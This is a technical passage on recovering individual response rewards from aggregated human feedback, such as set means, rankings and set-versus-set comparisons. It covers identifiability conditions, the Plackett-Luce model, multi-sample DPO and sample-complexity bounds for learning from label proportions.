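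*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) used such an arrangement, running 15 image generators on every prompt in a standard collection. Its raters compared pairs of images, which avoided the problem, but the generators could not have been ranked from one average score per prompt. The design of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human preferences, is safer because each prompt received responses from two different models out of 17. If only pair means were available, offsets could leave them unchanged only if the offsets of any two models that might share a prompt summed to zero. Where A can appear with B, B with C, and C with A, all three offsets must be zero.

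Research on ecological inference shows that varying the systems is not enough. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2025), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, estimate how types of people differ when only area averages are available. Their method requires the mix of types to vary between areas, and a fixed set of systems fails that requirement. It also requires the mix to be unrelated to unobserved differences in how each type behaves, after controlling for known characteristics of the area. They point out that, without any controls, an analyst would assume that white voters in Seattle have the same preferences as white voters in a heavily Republican rural area of Georgia.

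For an example with language models, take two equally good systems, A and B, whose responses all score 4 on easy prompts and 2 on hard ones. Each set for an easy prompt contains three responses from A and one from B, and each set for a hard prompt contains one from A and three from B. The means are 4 and 2. A developer who ignores difficulty and gives each system a single reward has to solve

0.75a + 0.25b = 4
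0.25a + 0.75b = 2

The solution is a = 5 and b = 1, so A appears four points better than B even though the two systems are equally good. Controlling for difficulty removes this false gap if the developer can measure difficulty and the mix of systems still varies among prompts of similar difficulty.

Publishers can also prevent the problem by averaging the same scores in more than one way. *Learning from Aggregated Data* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) considers models that predict a score by adding separate terms, such as one for the prompt and one for the system. All responses from one system share the same system term, so gradient descent on squared error can adjust it using only the total of their scores. Given one set of means by prompt and another by system, training such a model proceeds exactly as it would with the individual scores.

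### When every response has its own reward

The same issues reduce to simple arithmetic if a developer has a fixed list of responses and assumes nothing about how their rewards are related. The reward model is then a lookup table with one unknown number per response. Suppose each mean averages enough ratings to make noise negligible, and the means for three pairs are as follows.

{A, B}: 3
{B, C}: 4
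{A, C}: 5

The sums are then 6, 8 and 10. A's reward is the sum of the means for its two pairs minus the mean for the pair without A, which is 3 + 5 − 4 = 4. The same method gives B = 2 and C = 6. The means therefore determine all three rewards, even though no response was scored individually.

With a fourth response and four pairs, the method can fail:

{A, B}: 3
{B, C}: 4
{C, D}: 5.5
{D, A}: 4.5

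The rewards (4, 2, 6, 5) for A, B, C and D fit all four means, but so do (5, 1, 7, 4). D is better than A in the first solution and worse in the second. Adding any number t to A and C and subtracting it from B and D leaves all four means unchanged. The means still determine the difference between A and C and the difference between B and D, since C is 2 higher than A and D is 3 higher than B in every solution.

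If annotators rated on a scale from 1 to 7, every reward would also have to lie in that range. This limits t to between −2 and 1, so D could be anywhere from 5 points better than A to 1 point worse. McCartan and Kuriwaki report that in ecological inference such limits are often too wide to be useful, and that the ranges for different types of people almost always overlap. A fifth mean, for A and C together, would show which solution is correct, because it would be 5 under the first and 6 under the second.

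Three pairs are enough for three responses because they form a triangle. Shi, De Persis and colleagues (2019) prove the general rule in *Bias estimation in sensor networks*, while studying networks of faulty sensors. If each response is a point, each pair is a line, and the lines connect all the points, then the pair sums determine every value if and only if the lines contain a loop of odd length. An error of t at one end of a line leaves the pair's sum unchanged only if the error at the other end is −t, so the sign alternates along any path. Around an odd loop, the starting response would need errors of both t and −t, so t must be 0. Around the four-line loop A–B–C–D, the signs alternate consistently, so a nonzero error can leave all four sums unchanged.

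Pairwise choices are enough to recover the differences in reward between responses if a chain of comparisons connects them, with or without a loop. With mean scores, knowing the mean of A and B and the mean of B and C gives the difference between A and C, but not the difference between A and B.

For sets of any size, whether the rewards can be recovered depends on a membership matrix M, with one row per set and one column per response. In the row for a set of K responses, each member's entry is 1/K and all other entries are zero. The expected means are M · r, where r is the list of rewards, and another list fits equally well whenever M times its difference from r is zero. Hernández-Orozco and Zenil (2026), in *Learning 3D biophysical cell properties from 2D images and cell-population statistics*, prove that the means determine all the rewards if M has full column rank, meaning that no column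 is a weighted sum of the others. If M lacks full column rank, other rewards fit the means equally well, including some arbitrarily close to the true ones.

The two examples look like this in matrix form:

M for three pairs = [½ ½ 0; 0 ½ ½; ½ 0 ½], rank 3

M for four pairs = [½ ½ 0 0; 0 ½ ½ 0; 0 0 ½ ½; ½ 0 0 ½], rank 3

The second matrix has four columns but only rank three, one too low to recover all four rewards. The means of {A, B} and {C, D} must add up to the same total as the means of {B, C} and {D, A}, which is 8.5 in the example, so the fourth mean follows from the other three. For pairs, *Matrices in the Theory of Signed Simple Graphs* (2013) gives the rank as the number of responses minus the number of connected groups without an odd loop.

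The four-pair design also appears in *Projection matrices and the sweep operator*, which measures how much of the information about each comparison lies within blocks (here, the pairs). For A and C against B and D, all of it does, so the pair means contain none. For A and B against C and D, and for A and D against B and C, half lies within the pairs and the pair means contain the other half.

Full column rank requires at least as many sets as responses. Hernández-Orozco and Zenil show that reporting the mean of every possible set of K responses is always enough, if K is smaller than the total number of responses. Errors in the rewards leave every reported mean unchanged only if they add up to zero in each set. If two sets are identical except that one contains response A and the other contains response B, then A and B must have the same error. This holds for any two responses, so all the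 errors are equal, and they must be zero because they add up to zero in each set. Fewer sets can be enough if their matrix has full column rank.

A developer cannot create the missing rows by copying labels. If {A, B, C} has a mean of 4, giving each of its three pairs the label 4 would imply that all three rewards are 4. In the first example, the rewards average 4 but are 4, 2 and 6.

### Shared features

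Most responses in a preference dataset appear in only one set. Two responses that appear only in the same set have identical columns in M, so fitting a lookup table to the mean scores reveals nothing about the difference between their rewards. Estimating that difference requires assuming that similar responses have similar rewards.

Hernández-Orozco and Zenil face the same difficulty with blood cells. They want to estimate the volumes of individual red cells from photographs, but the laboratory's analyser reports only statistics for a whole blood sample, such as the mean and spread of the volumes, and no cell belongs to two people. They therefore apply one function to the image of every cell. If this function is a weighted sum of fixed features, r = η · φ, each mean provides an equation for the weights η, and there is one unknown per feature instead of one per response. A matrix whose rows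 are the average features of each set replaces the membership matrix, and exact means determine η if this new matrix has full column rank.

Suppose that the reward depends only on whether a response includes a worked example. One set has a response with an example and a response without, and its mean is 3. Another set has two new responses, both with examples, and its mean is 4. A response with an example is then worth 4 and one without is worth 2, although no response appeared in both sets. If every set instead paired one response with an example and one without, the mix of features would never change, and only the average of the two rewards could be recovered. A model with shared features can therefore be learned without repeating responses across sets, but the sets must still differ in their mix of features.

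Neural networks learn their own features, so nobody can check the rank condition in advance. A very flexible network can behave almost like a lookup table on its training data, matching every mean while getting the individual rewards wrong. Hernández-Orozco and Zenil stress that using one network for all items does not by itself guarantee the rank condition. A simpler model rules out more of the wrong answers, but it makes systematic errors if its features omit something that people care about.

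### Shared noise and raters who do not average

When one annotator scores all K responses, the errors may be correlated. If any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is

σ² · (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

For four responses and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean score is 0.625σ², compared with 0.25σ² when errors are independent. The developer needs more data, but the expected mean is still the average reward, so the proof for random sets still holds with a different variance. Dependence between errors is therefore less harmful for this kind of summary than one might expect from the general warning by Zhang and colleagues.

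The recovered rewards can be biased if the errors depend on which responses are in the set. For example, if harsh annotators see more responses from one system, that system's estimated reward falls. Randomly assigning annotators prevents this, but it does not prevent contrast effects, in which a decent answer looks poor beside an excellent one. Suppose a response's score falls by 0.2 points for each point by which the average reward of the other responses in the set exceeds some typical value m, and rises at the same rate when that average is below m. The set's expected mean score is then 0.8 times its average reward plus 0.2m, so the recovered rewards have the right order, but the differences between them are 20% too small.

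Correlated errors do more damage when a method relies on the spread of the means as well as their expected values. If annotators call two responses good with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the expected share of good labels is 0.6, the same as for two responses with probabilities of 0.6 each. But if the labels are independent, annotators call both responses good 27% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second. Ma and colleagues' method uses such differences, and they prove that adding this kind of information can only narrow the set of classifiers that fit. Yes-or-no labels can therefore identify more than the Gaussian model allows, including some differences between systems on a fixed roster. However, an annotator's generous or harsh mood also makes matching labels more common, so a developer may mistake its effect for similar quality in the two responses.

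Raters who grade a whole set with one number may not average the individual scores. Hernández-Orozco and Zenil show that some alternatives are harmless if the developer knows the rule. If a rater takes the geometric mean of positive scores, the logarithm of each label is the ordinary mean of the log scores, and the same rank condition applies. Unequal weights are riskier. If a rater counts the worst of three responses twice, scores of 4, 4 and 1 produce a grade of 2.5 instead of 3, and a developer who expects plain averages will underestimate the responses that keep receiving the extra weight.

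Some raters may grade a set by its weakest response. If the true rewards for A, B and C are 4, 2 and 6, such a rater would give 2 to {A, B}, 2 to {B, C} and 4 to {A, C}. Treating these grades as means yields rewards of 4, 0 and 4, so A and C appear equal although C is two points better. The developer gets no warning of the error, because three unknown rewards can always be chosen to fit the three grades perfectly.

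A grade for all three responses together would expose the mistake, since the rater would give 2 while the fitted rewards predict about 2.7. Developers can look for such discrepancies whenever they have more sets than unknowns. McCartan and Kuriwaki offer a similar formal test for ecological inference, but it has limited power. They recommend relying mainly on a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how much the results would change if the assumption were wrong by a given amount.

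## What can be recovered when only the order of responses or sets is reported?

As with pairwise choices, the developer can estimate differences in reward from how often annotators rank the worse option higher. Ranking K responses gives more information than choosing between two, but naming the better of two sets gives only one bit, which depends on every response in both sets. In either case, the developer can recover the rewards up to a constant if the noise model is correct and, for sets, the mix of responses is suitable.

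### The probability of a ranking

Suppose an annotator ranks three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, and each latent score equals the reward plus Gumbel noise of scale 1. The probability of this ranking then has a simple formula, called the Plackett-Luce model. To derive it, start with the two lower responses. The density for response 2 scoring z while response 3 scores less is

e^(r2 − z) · exp(−S · e^(−z)), where S = e^r2 + e^r3

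which can be rearranged as

(e^r2 / S) · [S · e^(−z) · exp(−S · e^(−z))]

The first factor is the Bradley-Terry probability that response 2 beats response 3. The factor in square brackets is the density of a Gumbel variable with location log S, and it would be the same if response 3 had won. So the higher of the two scores has the same distribution whichever response achieves it. Response 1 in effect faces a single rival with reward log S, whatever the order of the other two, and the probabilities multiply:

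P(1, 2, 3) = e^r1 / (e^r1 + e^r2 + e^r3) × e^r2 / (e^r2 + e^r3)

For rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the probability that an annotator puts the three responses in the correct order is 0.665 × 0.731, or about 0.49. With more responses, the same step repeats, as if the annotator picked the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on.

Zhang and colleagues point out that Gaussian noise lacks these properties. The maximum of two Gaussian scores is not Gaussian, and its distribution depends on which response won. The order 1, 2, 3 requires both Z1 − Z2 and Z2 − Z3 to be positive, but these differences share Z2, so the probability does not split into a product. For K responses, the probability is an integral over K − 1 dimensions, which a computer has to approximate. This makes training harder, but the pairwise choices contained in every ranking still identify the reward differences.

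Under Plackett-Luce, the odds between responses A and B are the same whatever else is in the set, a property that economists call Luce's choice axiom. Near-copies, which a developer can easily get by sampling one language model repeatedly, can violate it. Suppose A and B are equally good and the third response is almost identical to B. If annotators first choose between A's approach and the one the other two share, A wins half the time and the other two win a quarter each. A Plackett-Luce fit then puts A's reward log 2, or 0.69, above B's, and predicts that A would beat B alone 67% of the time instead of 50%.

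### Full rankings, pairs and single winners

OpenAI's InstructGPT project collected rankings but split each ranking of K responses into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and trained on them as if they were independent. The pairs are dependent because a ranking cannot contain a cycle, such as 1 beating 2, 2 beating 3 and 3 beating 1. In the example with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, independent pairs would form a cycle about 13% of the time. Each pair on its own still follows Bradley-Terry, so treating the pairs as independent does not bias the result in large samples. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that splitting rankings into pairs and using the full ranking likelihood both converge when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the full likelihood has the smaller variance in large samples.

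The gain is modest when the responses are equally good. The variance formulas then imply that splitting requires about 4% more rankings for K = 3 and 14% more for K = 9, and never more than a third more.

Zhu and colleagues also show that good reward estimates do not guarantee good decisions. For any number of comparisons, there are cases where the response with the highest estimated reward is worse than the best response by at least 0.1 on average. A response that annotators rarely compared can get the highest estimate by chance, so they propose lowering the estimates for responses about which the data provide little information.

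If the annotator names only the best response, the likelihood is just the first factor of the Plackett-Luce formula. In the example, the three responses win 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The ratio of the last two shares is e^(r2 − r3), so the gap between responses 2 and 3 is identifiable even though they usually lose. To match the precision of full rankings, a developer would need about 1.3 times as many sets for the gap between responses 1 and 2, and 3.2 times as many for the gap between 2 and 3, because response 3 seldom wins.

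It is less clear whether the extra places help in practice. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) used a reward model in place of annotators to rank five responses per prompt, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the results. With the Plackett-Luce likelihood, the trained model beat the AlpacaEval 2 reference answers 48.1% of the time when the data identified only the best response and 47.7% when they identified the top two in order. The standard error was about 1.7 points, so including second place made no measurable difference. DPO trained on the pairs implied by the same top-two lists reached only 38.5%. The theoretical disadvantage of splitting rankings into pairs is much too small to explain that gap, and the theory assumes random errors, which a fixed reward model does not make.

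The best result on this benchmark, 53.0%, came from a different noise model, Mallows-RMJ, in which choice probabilities depend only on each response's place in the true order. The better of two responses wins equally often whether it is slightly better or far better, so no amount of data can reveal the size of the gap. Tang and Feng suggest that ignoring the gaps makes training more robust. Another possible reason is that their judge always ranked the same texts in the same way, so how often a worse response beat a better one gave no information about gaps. Human annotators make random errors, so the comparison could turn out differently with them.

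Some annotators sort responses into tiers instead of a strict order. Plackett-Luce gives ties a probability of zero, so *Beyond Pairs* (2026) compares each response only with those in lower tiers. This avoids inventing an order within a tier, but it also discards the ties, which suggest that the tied responses have similar rewards.

### When one set beats another

Now suppose the annotator sees two sets of K responses and reports only which set is better on average. If each latent score has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the sets have average rewards m1 and m2, then the difference between their mean scores has variance 2σ²/K. Set 1 wins with probability

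P(set 1 beats set 2) = Φ((m1 − m2) · √K / (√2 · σ))

The identification proof for pairs needs only one extra step. Another reward function fits equally well only if it implies the same m1 − m2 for almost every pair of sets. If D is its error on each response, the average of D over set 1 must therefore equal the average over set 2. When all 2K responses are independent draws from one distribution, the difference between these averages has variance

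2 · Var(D) / K

which is zero only if D is constant. The comparisons thus identify the reward up to a constant, or up to one constant per prompt if both sets always answer the same prompt.

Set comparisons can also identify the gap between systems A and B if set 1 always comes from A and set 2 from B, because the errors must then be constant within each system and equal across the two. If every set instead contains one response from each of K systems, offsets between systems cancel, as they do for mean scores.

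Statisticians studying teams solved the problem for a fixed list of responses with no shared features. *A Generalized Bradley-Terry Model* (Huang, Lin and Weng, 2004) extended that model from contests between individuals to contests between teams. A later version, *Ranking Individuals by Group Comparisons* (Huang, Lin and Weng, 2008), defines a team's ability as the sum of its members' abilities and represents each contest by a row with 1 for members of one team, −1 for members of the other and 0 for everyone else. As with set means, the data determine every individual value if and only if the matrix of these rows has full column rank.

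Teams of equal size can never meet that condition. Each row sums to zero, so adding a constant to every ability changes nothing, and the rank is at most one less than the number of individuals. That rank is enough to recover all the differences. With four responses, three contests achieve it:

{A, B} against {C, D}
{A, C} against {B, D}
{A, D} against {B, C}

Given enough repetitions, the win rates determine the difference between the two sums in each contest. Adding the three differences gives 3A − B − C − D, which is four times the difference between A's reward and the average of all four rewards.

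Sets of unequal size can fix the constant too, provided the annotator compares sums. For random sets of K1 and K2 responses, the expected squared difference between the summed errors is

(K1 + K2) · Var(D) + (K1 − K2)² · (E[D])²

If K1 and K2 differ, this is zero only when D is zero for almost every response. This is because a choice between three suggestions and two depends partly on whether an extra suggestion is worth having, which gives the reward scale a natural zero. Comparing means provides no such zero, because adding a constant to every reward raises both means equally. A developer therefore has to know which comparison annotators are making. If every response has a reward of 3 and annotators compare means, sets of three and sets of two win equally often. A developer who assumed that annotators were comparing sums would conclude that every response has a reward of zero.

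### Where the noise enters

The probability formula above assumes that errors occur in the individual scores. *TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel) makes this assumption in Microsoft's rating system for online games. Each player's performance varies around their skill, and a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, so larger teams have noisier totals. If rewards vary between responses with standard deviation s, the typical gap between the sums of two random sets of K responses is s · √(2K), and the noise in that gap is σ · √(2K). Their ratio is s/σ for every K, the same as for a single pair of responses.

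Huang and colleagues instead give each team one noise term of fixed size, however many members it has. A person who reads eight long responses and forms one overall impression might well make this kind of error. If the person compares means, the noise obscures more of the difference as sets grow, because the typical gap between means shrinks. The typical gap between sums grows, so the noise matters less if the person compares those.

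The table shows how often an annotator would name the truly better set if rewards and noise were both Gaussian, with s equal to the noise level of a single response.

| Noise model | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate noise on each response | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Fixed noise on each set's mean | 75% | 65% | 58% |
| Fixed noise on each set's sum | 75% | 85% | 92% |

Even where accuracy stays at 75%, comparing larger sets provides less information about each response, because a single bit reflects 2K rewards. If all sets are the same size and the noise is Gaussian, choosing the wrong row only multiplies every estimated reward by the same factor. If set sizes vary, the wrong row can distort the estimated rewards relative to each other. A developer can check which row applies by including some comparisons between two single responses and seeing whether upsets become more or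 less frequent as sets grow.

Evidence from real teams suggests that adding up individual abilities is a fair but imperfect approximation. In test data from the video game Halo 2, TrueSkill predicted the wrong order in 32% of one-on-one games, 35% of games between teams of four and 38% of games between teams of eight. For teams of four, it did slightly worse than an adaptation of the older Elo chess rating system and was also worse at identifying even matches. Herbrich and colleagues suspect that skills do not simply add up in these games, most of which were capture-the-flag.

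Huang and colleagues tested their models on 231 matches from the 2005 world bridge championship, in which each team fields two partnerships at a time. A simple average of team results ranked one American partnership 25th of 69, presumably because it had strong teammates, whereas four of the five team models ranked it between 65th and 67th. But the models predicted unseen matches hardly better than chance, so their accuracy does not confirm the lower rank. Any two national teams met only once, so removing a match from the training data left no other direct evidence of how those teams compared. Even when abilities are identifiable in principle, estimates of them can be very uncertain after one tournament.

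### Training language models on set comparisons

*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. Its multi-sample DPO takes two sets of k responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better set. It averages the DPO reward, τ · log(π/π_ref), over each set and puts the difference between the two averages into the Bradley-Terry loss. With k = 1 this is ordinary DPO. The loss corresponds to comparing set means with logistic noise that does not shrink as k grows. The paper also adapts IPO, a related method that pushes the difference between the set averages towards a fixed target instead of maximising a likelihood.

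In most of the experiments, the researchers knew which set was supposed to be better from how they had built it. In one, they gave Llama 3-8B and the much larger Llama 3-70B the same prompts and labelled the larger model's responses as the better set, without checking any of them. Training a smaller model on sets of up to five responses worked better than training on single pairs, and larger sets generally helped, except with IPO at size five.

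The likely reason is that averaging makes such labels more accurate. If response quality has a standard deviation of 1 in both models and the larger model is better by 0.5 on average, one of its responses beats one from the smaller model 64% of the time, but the mean of five of its responses beats the mean of five from the smaller model 79% of the time. (The table above shows no such improvement for separate noise because its sets come from a single source, so the typical gap between their means also shrinks as K grows.) When GPT-4o judged the sets instead, which the researchers treated as noise-free labelling, larger sets had no clear advantage. Set comparisons were therefore useful here as an easy way to reduce labelling errors, and developers with reliable judgements of single pairs would gain little from them.

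The other experiments concern qualities of a set of responses rather than of any single response. For a prompt asking for a random whole number, 3 is no better than 7, but a model that nearly always answers 7 is doing badly. Wang and colleagues built about 3,000 pairs of sets in which the better set was evenly spread and the worse one was not. On 100 test prompts, training with multi-sample DPO gave more varied answers than ordinary DPO 80% of the time, and multi-sample IPO beat ordinary IPO 95% of the time. They also trained an image generator on sets of six pictures of people in various occupations, with race and gender balanced in the better set. A diversity index that equals 0.5 for an even split between men and women rose from 0.11 to 0.28 with ordinary DPO and to 0.35 with sets of six.

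The reward of a set is still the average of the rewards given to its members separately. Such an average cannot represent a preference for variety, so these results do not show that the models learned one. If 7 is common in the losing sets, training lowers its reward and raises the others. The same rewards would then rank {2, 2, 2} above {2, 5, 7}. The model learns a correction to its current tendencies, and ordinary DPO can also learn such a correction from single responses. On 99% of the prompts in the number experiment, ordinary DPO already gave more varied answers than plain fine-tuning.

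Other methods contrast sets without any loss of individual labels. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, divide the responses to a prompt into accepted and rejected sets, using human labels or reward-model scores, and maximise

(sum of e^r over accepted responses) / (sum of e^r over all responses)

where r is the DPO reward. One version of the method also gives more weight to responses whose scores are far from the prompt's average, so it needs a score for every response. The method's good benchmark results are thus evidence that using more responses helps, but not that a developer can do without individual judgements. *GroupDPO* (2026) likewise reports that training on groups of positive and negative responses works better than training on single pairs.

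The formula could be used with labels for whole sets, but it assumes that annotators prefer the set containing the single best response. Under Plackett-Luce, it gives the probability that this response is in the accepted set. Suppose one set has rewards of 4 and 0 and another has two rewards of 2.5. Such an annotator prefers the first set about 70% of the time, while the loss used in multi-sample DPO, which compares means, predicts 38%. With independent draws, these comparisons also identify the reward up to a constant. Sets of unequal size would not fix that constant, because adding it to every reward multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

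Judging variety properly requires a score for the whole set. *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trains models to generate molecules by rewarding each molecule for usefulness and giving each group a separate diversity score, which is compared with the scores of other groups generated under the same conditions. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) also compared whole sets, asking human participants which of two grids of four images had more variety. It collected ten answers per comparison, but used them only to evaluate image generators, not to train them. A reward model that scores images one at a time could not learn from those answers how much each image contributed, because an image's contribution to variety depends on the other three.

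## How is a reward model trained on set means, and how many sets does it need?

A developer can fit the average prediction for a set to the published mean, fit every response's prediction to that mean, or convert the mean into an unbiased label for each response and train on those labels. All three methods can recover differences in reward from random sets. But for that purpose, each mean provides only about as much information as one individual rating, no matter how many ratings went into it.

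### Three training methods

Suppose there are m sets of K responses, and Y_s is the published mean of set s. The set-level loss compares that mean with the average prediction:

L_set(r) = (1/m) Σ_s (Y_s − (r(X_s1) + … + r(X_sK))/K)²

1. Score all K responses in a set with the current reward model.
2. Subtract the average score from the published mean.
3. Adjust the model so that all K scores move towards closing the gap, with equal force on each.

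If the noise is Gaussian with fixed variance, this is maximum likelihood estimation, and it recovers the rewards when the sets are random. *PriorBoost* (Javanmard, Fahrbach and Mirrokni, 2024) notes one practical drawback, which is that all K responses in a set must be in the same training batch.

The instance-level loss compares the mean with each response's own prediction:

L_inst(r) = (1/(mK)) Σ_s Σ_i (Y_s − r(X_si))²

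1. Copy the published mean onto each response in the set.
2. Forget the grouping and train by ordinary regression.

Debiasing corrects the label before copying it. The method comes from Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues, in *Easy Learning from Label Proportions*, who developed it for yes-or-no labels in 2023. For ratings and squared error it amounts to using

Ỹ_s = K · Y_s − (K − 1) · μ

where μ is the mean rating in the whole population of responses.

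1. Average all the published means to estimate μ.
2. Compute Ỹ_s for each set and copy it onto the set's responses.
3. Train by ordinary regression.

For sets of four and a population mean μ of 2.5, a published mean of 3.5 becomes a label of 6.5, and a published mean of 1.5 becomes −1.5. Both labels are off the scale if annotators rated from 0 to 4, but they are right on average. If a response has reward r0 and the other three in its set are random, the expected sum of the four ratings is r0 + 3μ, so subtracting 3μ leaves r0.

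### Why the instance-level loss shrinks rewards

Regression with squared error converges to the average label of each response. With independent draws, a response's companions have an average reward of μ whatever the response is, so the instance-level loss converges to

f(X) = (r0(X) + (K − 1) · μ) / K = r0(X)/K + (1 − 1/K) · μ

Every difference in reward is K times too small, but the order is correct. If the K responses are independent draws from one language model for a shared prompt x, the same formula holds with the prompt's mean μ(x) in place of μ. The second term then depends only on the prompt, so it does not affect the optimal policy.

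Policy training can absorb the shrinkage too. Dividing the KL coefficient τ by K gives

E[r0/K] − (τ/K) · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = (1/K) · (E[r0] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref))

and the policy that maximises the right-hand side is the one that the true reward would have produced. In the earlier example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, shrinkage by four would leave the optimal policy at 27%, 32% and 41%, close to the reference policy's 20%, 30% and 50%. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.25 restores the original 53%, 29% and 18%.

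Debiasing does the same job earlier. For an unregularised linear model with a constant term, the debiased fit is exactly K times the instance-level fit, minus a constant. It is therefore the same method on a different scale, and its advantage is that the rewards come out in the units of the ratings. (With sets that share a prompt, one global μ leaves a side effect: a prompt whose responses are one point better than average looks K points better. This is harmless for the policy but not for a fixed quality threshold.)

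Adjusting τ fails when the average reward of a response's companions depends on the response. Suppose that each set contains one response from system A and one from system B, and that on some prompt A's responses have an average reward of 4 and B's an average of 2. A response from A with a reward of 3.5 gets an expected label of (3.5 + 2)/2 = 2.75. A response from B with a reward of 2.5 gets (2.5 + 4)/2 = 3.25, so the worse response has the higher label. Set means cannot reveal the gap between the systems in this design, whatever the loss, but a model trained with the instance-level loss will still score the two systems as equally good on average.

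Using a single τ also fails when K depends on the prompt. If coding prompts have sets of two and all other prompts have sets of eight, differences shrink by a factor of two on coding prompts and eight on the rest, so no single τ corrects both. Debiasing each label with its own K corrects both.

Yes-or-no labels cause a subtler problem if the reward is the log-odds of a good label. The fitted rewards stay in the right order, but their relative sizes change. Suppose half of all responses are good and each set has four members. Responses with true probabilities of 90% and 99% get fitted probabilities of 60% and 62%. Their log-odds fall from 2.2 to 0.41 and from 4.6 to 0.50, which are reductions by factors of about five and nine.

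The most serious failure comes from limited data. If each prompt has only one set, all responses to that prompt carry the same label. A flexible reward model can then fit the training data perfectly by giving all responses to a prompt the same reward, which leaves nothing for the policy to learn. The limit r0/K applies to unlimited data, or to a model that has to generalise across prompts.

### Choosing a loss

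This last failure reflects a general relationship between the two losses, which Javanmard, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Aggregate responses*, describe. Write r_i for the predictions in a set and r̄ for their average. Then

(1/K) Σ (Y − r_i)² = (Y − r̄)² + (1/K) Σ (r_i − r̄)²

The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero, so the instance-level loss is the set-level loss plus a penalty on how much predictions vary within a set. When several reward functions fit the means equally well, the penalty favours the one whose predictions vary least within sets. Javanmard and colleagues also propose multiplying the penalty by a number between 0 and 1, which gives a range of losses between the set-level and instance-level ones.

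Such a penalty introduces bias but reduces the error due to noise. Javanmard and colleagues calculate both effects exactly for a linear model with independent Gaussian features, in the limit where the numbers of ratings and features grow in proportion. The table applies their formulas to sets of four, assuming that rewards have the same variance across responses as the noise in one rating. Each entry is the expected squared error of a predicted reward, and always predicting the average would give an error of 1. The debiasing row comes from multiplying the instance-level rewards by four.

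| Training data and method | 8 ratings per feature | 40 ratings per feature | 400 ratings per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Set means, set-level loss | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| Set means, instance-level loss | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Set means, debiased labels | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.018 |

The instance-level loss has lower error than the set-level loss when data are scarce, but its error levels off near (1 − 1/K)², or 0.56. With 8 ratings per feature, it beats the set-level loss if the reward variance is less than about 1.6 times the noise variance. With 40, that threshold falls to about 0.18 times. This comparison counts shrinkage as an error, but a developer who only wants to train a policy can correct for shrinkage by adjusting τ, so the row for debiased labels is the relevant one in that case.

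With plenty of data, debiased labels are still worse than the set-level loss. Given a response, the variance of its debiased label is

K · σ² + (K − 1) · V

where σ² is the variance of the noise and V is the variance of rewards across responses. The V term arises because regression on one response at a time treats the companions' rewards as noise. The set-level loss predicts those rewards and so removes them. In the example V equals σ², and debiasing needs 7/4 as many ratings for the same accuracy.

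The set-level loss also has a weakness when the model cannot represent the true rewards. Errors in the differences between items partly cancel within a set, so the loss gives errors in the overall level K times as much relative weight as individual ratings would. Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues constructed an example with 100,000 items in sets of 500. About 86% of the labels were positive, but their model had no constant term and its predictions averaged about 50% whatever its parameters were. During training, the set-level loss fell while the loss on individual test labels rose. The debiased loss tracked the individual loss.

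Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions*, correct the weighting without giving up the set-level comparison. With r̄_s for the average prediction in set s and r̄ for the average prediction over all responses, their loss for one set is

K · ((Y_s − μ) − (r̄_s − r̄))² + (r̄ − μ)²

The first part of the loss measures errors in differences, and the second measures the error in the level. For random sets, the expected value of the whole loss equals the squared error on individual labels, even if the model is wrong. In a small simulation, its variance stayed near 0.034 for most set sizes between 2 and 256, while the variance of the earlier debiased losses grew in proportion to set size.

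Debiasing yes-or-no labels can cause problems when a model is trained with cross-entropy. A debiased label of 1.5 gives the answer "bad" a weight of −0.5, so the loss falls without limit as the model becomes certain that the response is good. Ma and colleagues found that some networks trained on debiased cross-entropy losses predicted the same class for every input. Squared error cannot fall below zero, even with debiased labels.

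### How many examples the guarantees require

Theorists have studied this question mainly for label proportions, where each label is yes or no and the published mean is the share of yeses. They measure *regret*, how much worse the learned model predicts individual labels than the best model in its class. With n individually labelled examples, regret typically falls as 1/√n, but it can fall as 1/n in the *realisable* case, where the class contains the best possible predictor.

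For n examples in random, non-overlapping sets of size K, Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues proved a regret bound of order K/√n for any bounded loss. At that rate, a developer would need K² times as many examples as with individual labels to reach the same regret, or 16 times as many for sets of four. In 2024, Li, Chen, Javanmard and Mirrokni achieved a faster rate of K³/n, but only for squared error and labels without noise. Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues then improved the rates for squared error to K/n in the realisable case and √(K/n) otherwise, apart from logarithmic factors, so that either case requires only K times as many examples as individual labels do.

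*Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2026) extends the √(K/n) result to losses that can be arbitrarily large, including cross-entropy, if their second moments are finite. It also extends the K/n result to a wider family of losses, which includes cross-entropy if the model's log-odds are bounded. If the sets differ in size, the average size replaces K.

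The method uses the fact that any loss on a yes-or-no label y can be written as f1 + y · f2, where f1 and f2 depend only on the prediction. The predictions are visible, so the only unknown is the average of y · f2, which equals the average of y times the average of f2, plus their covariance. In random sets of K items, the covariance between the label total and the f2 total is K times the covariance for one item, so the per-item covariance can be estimated from set totals alone. The variance of this estimate has a bound that does not depend on K, whereas the variance of the 2023 estimate grows with K. This accounts for the improvement from K/√n to √(K/n).

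The number of sets is m = n/K, so the new rates are 1/√m and 1/m. The guarantee therefore depends on how many means the developer has, not on how many ratings went into them.

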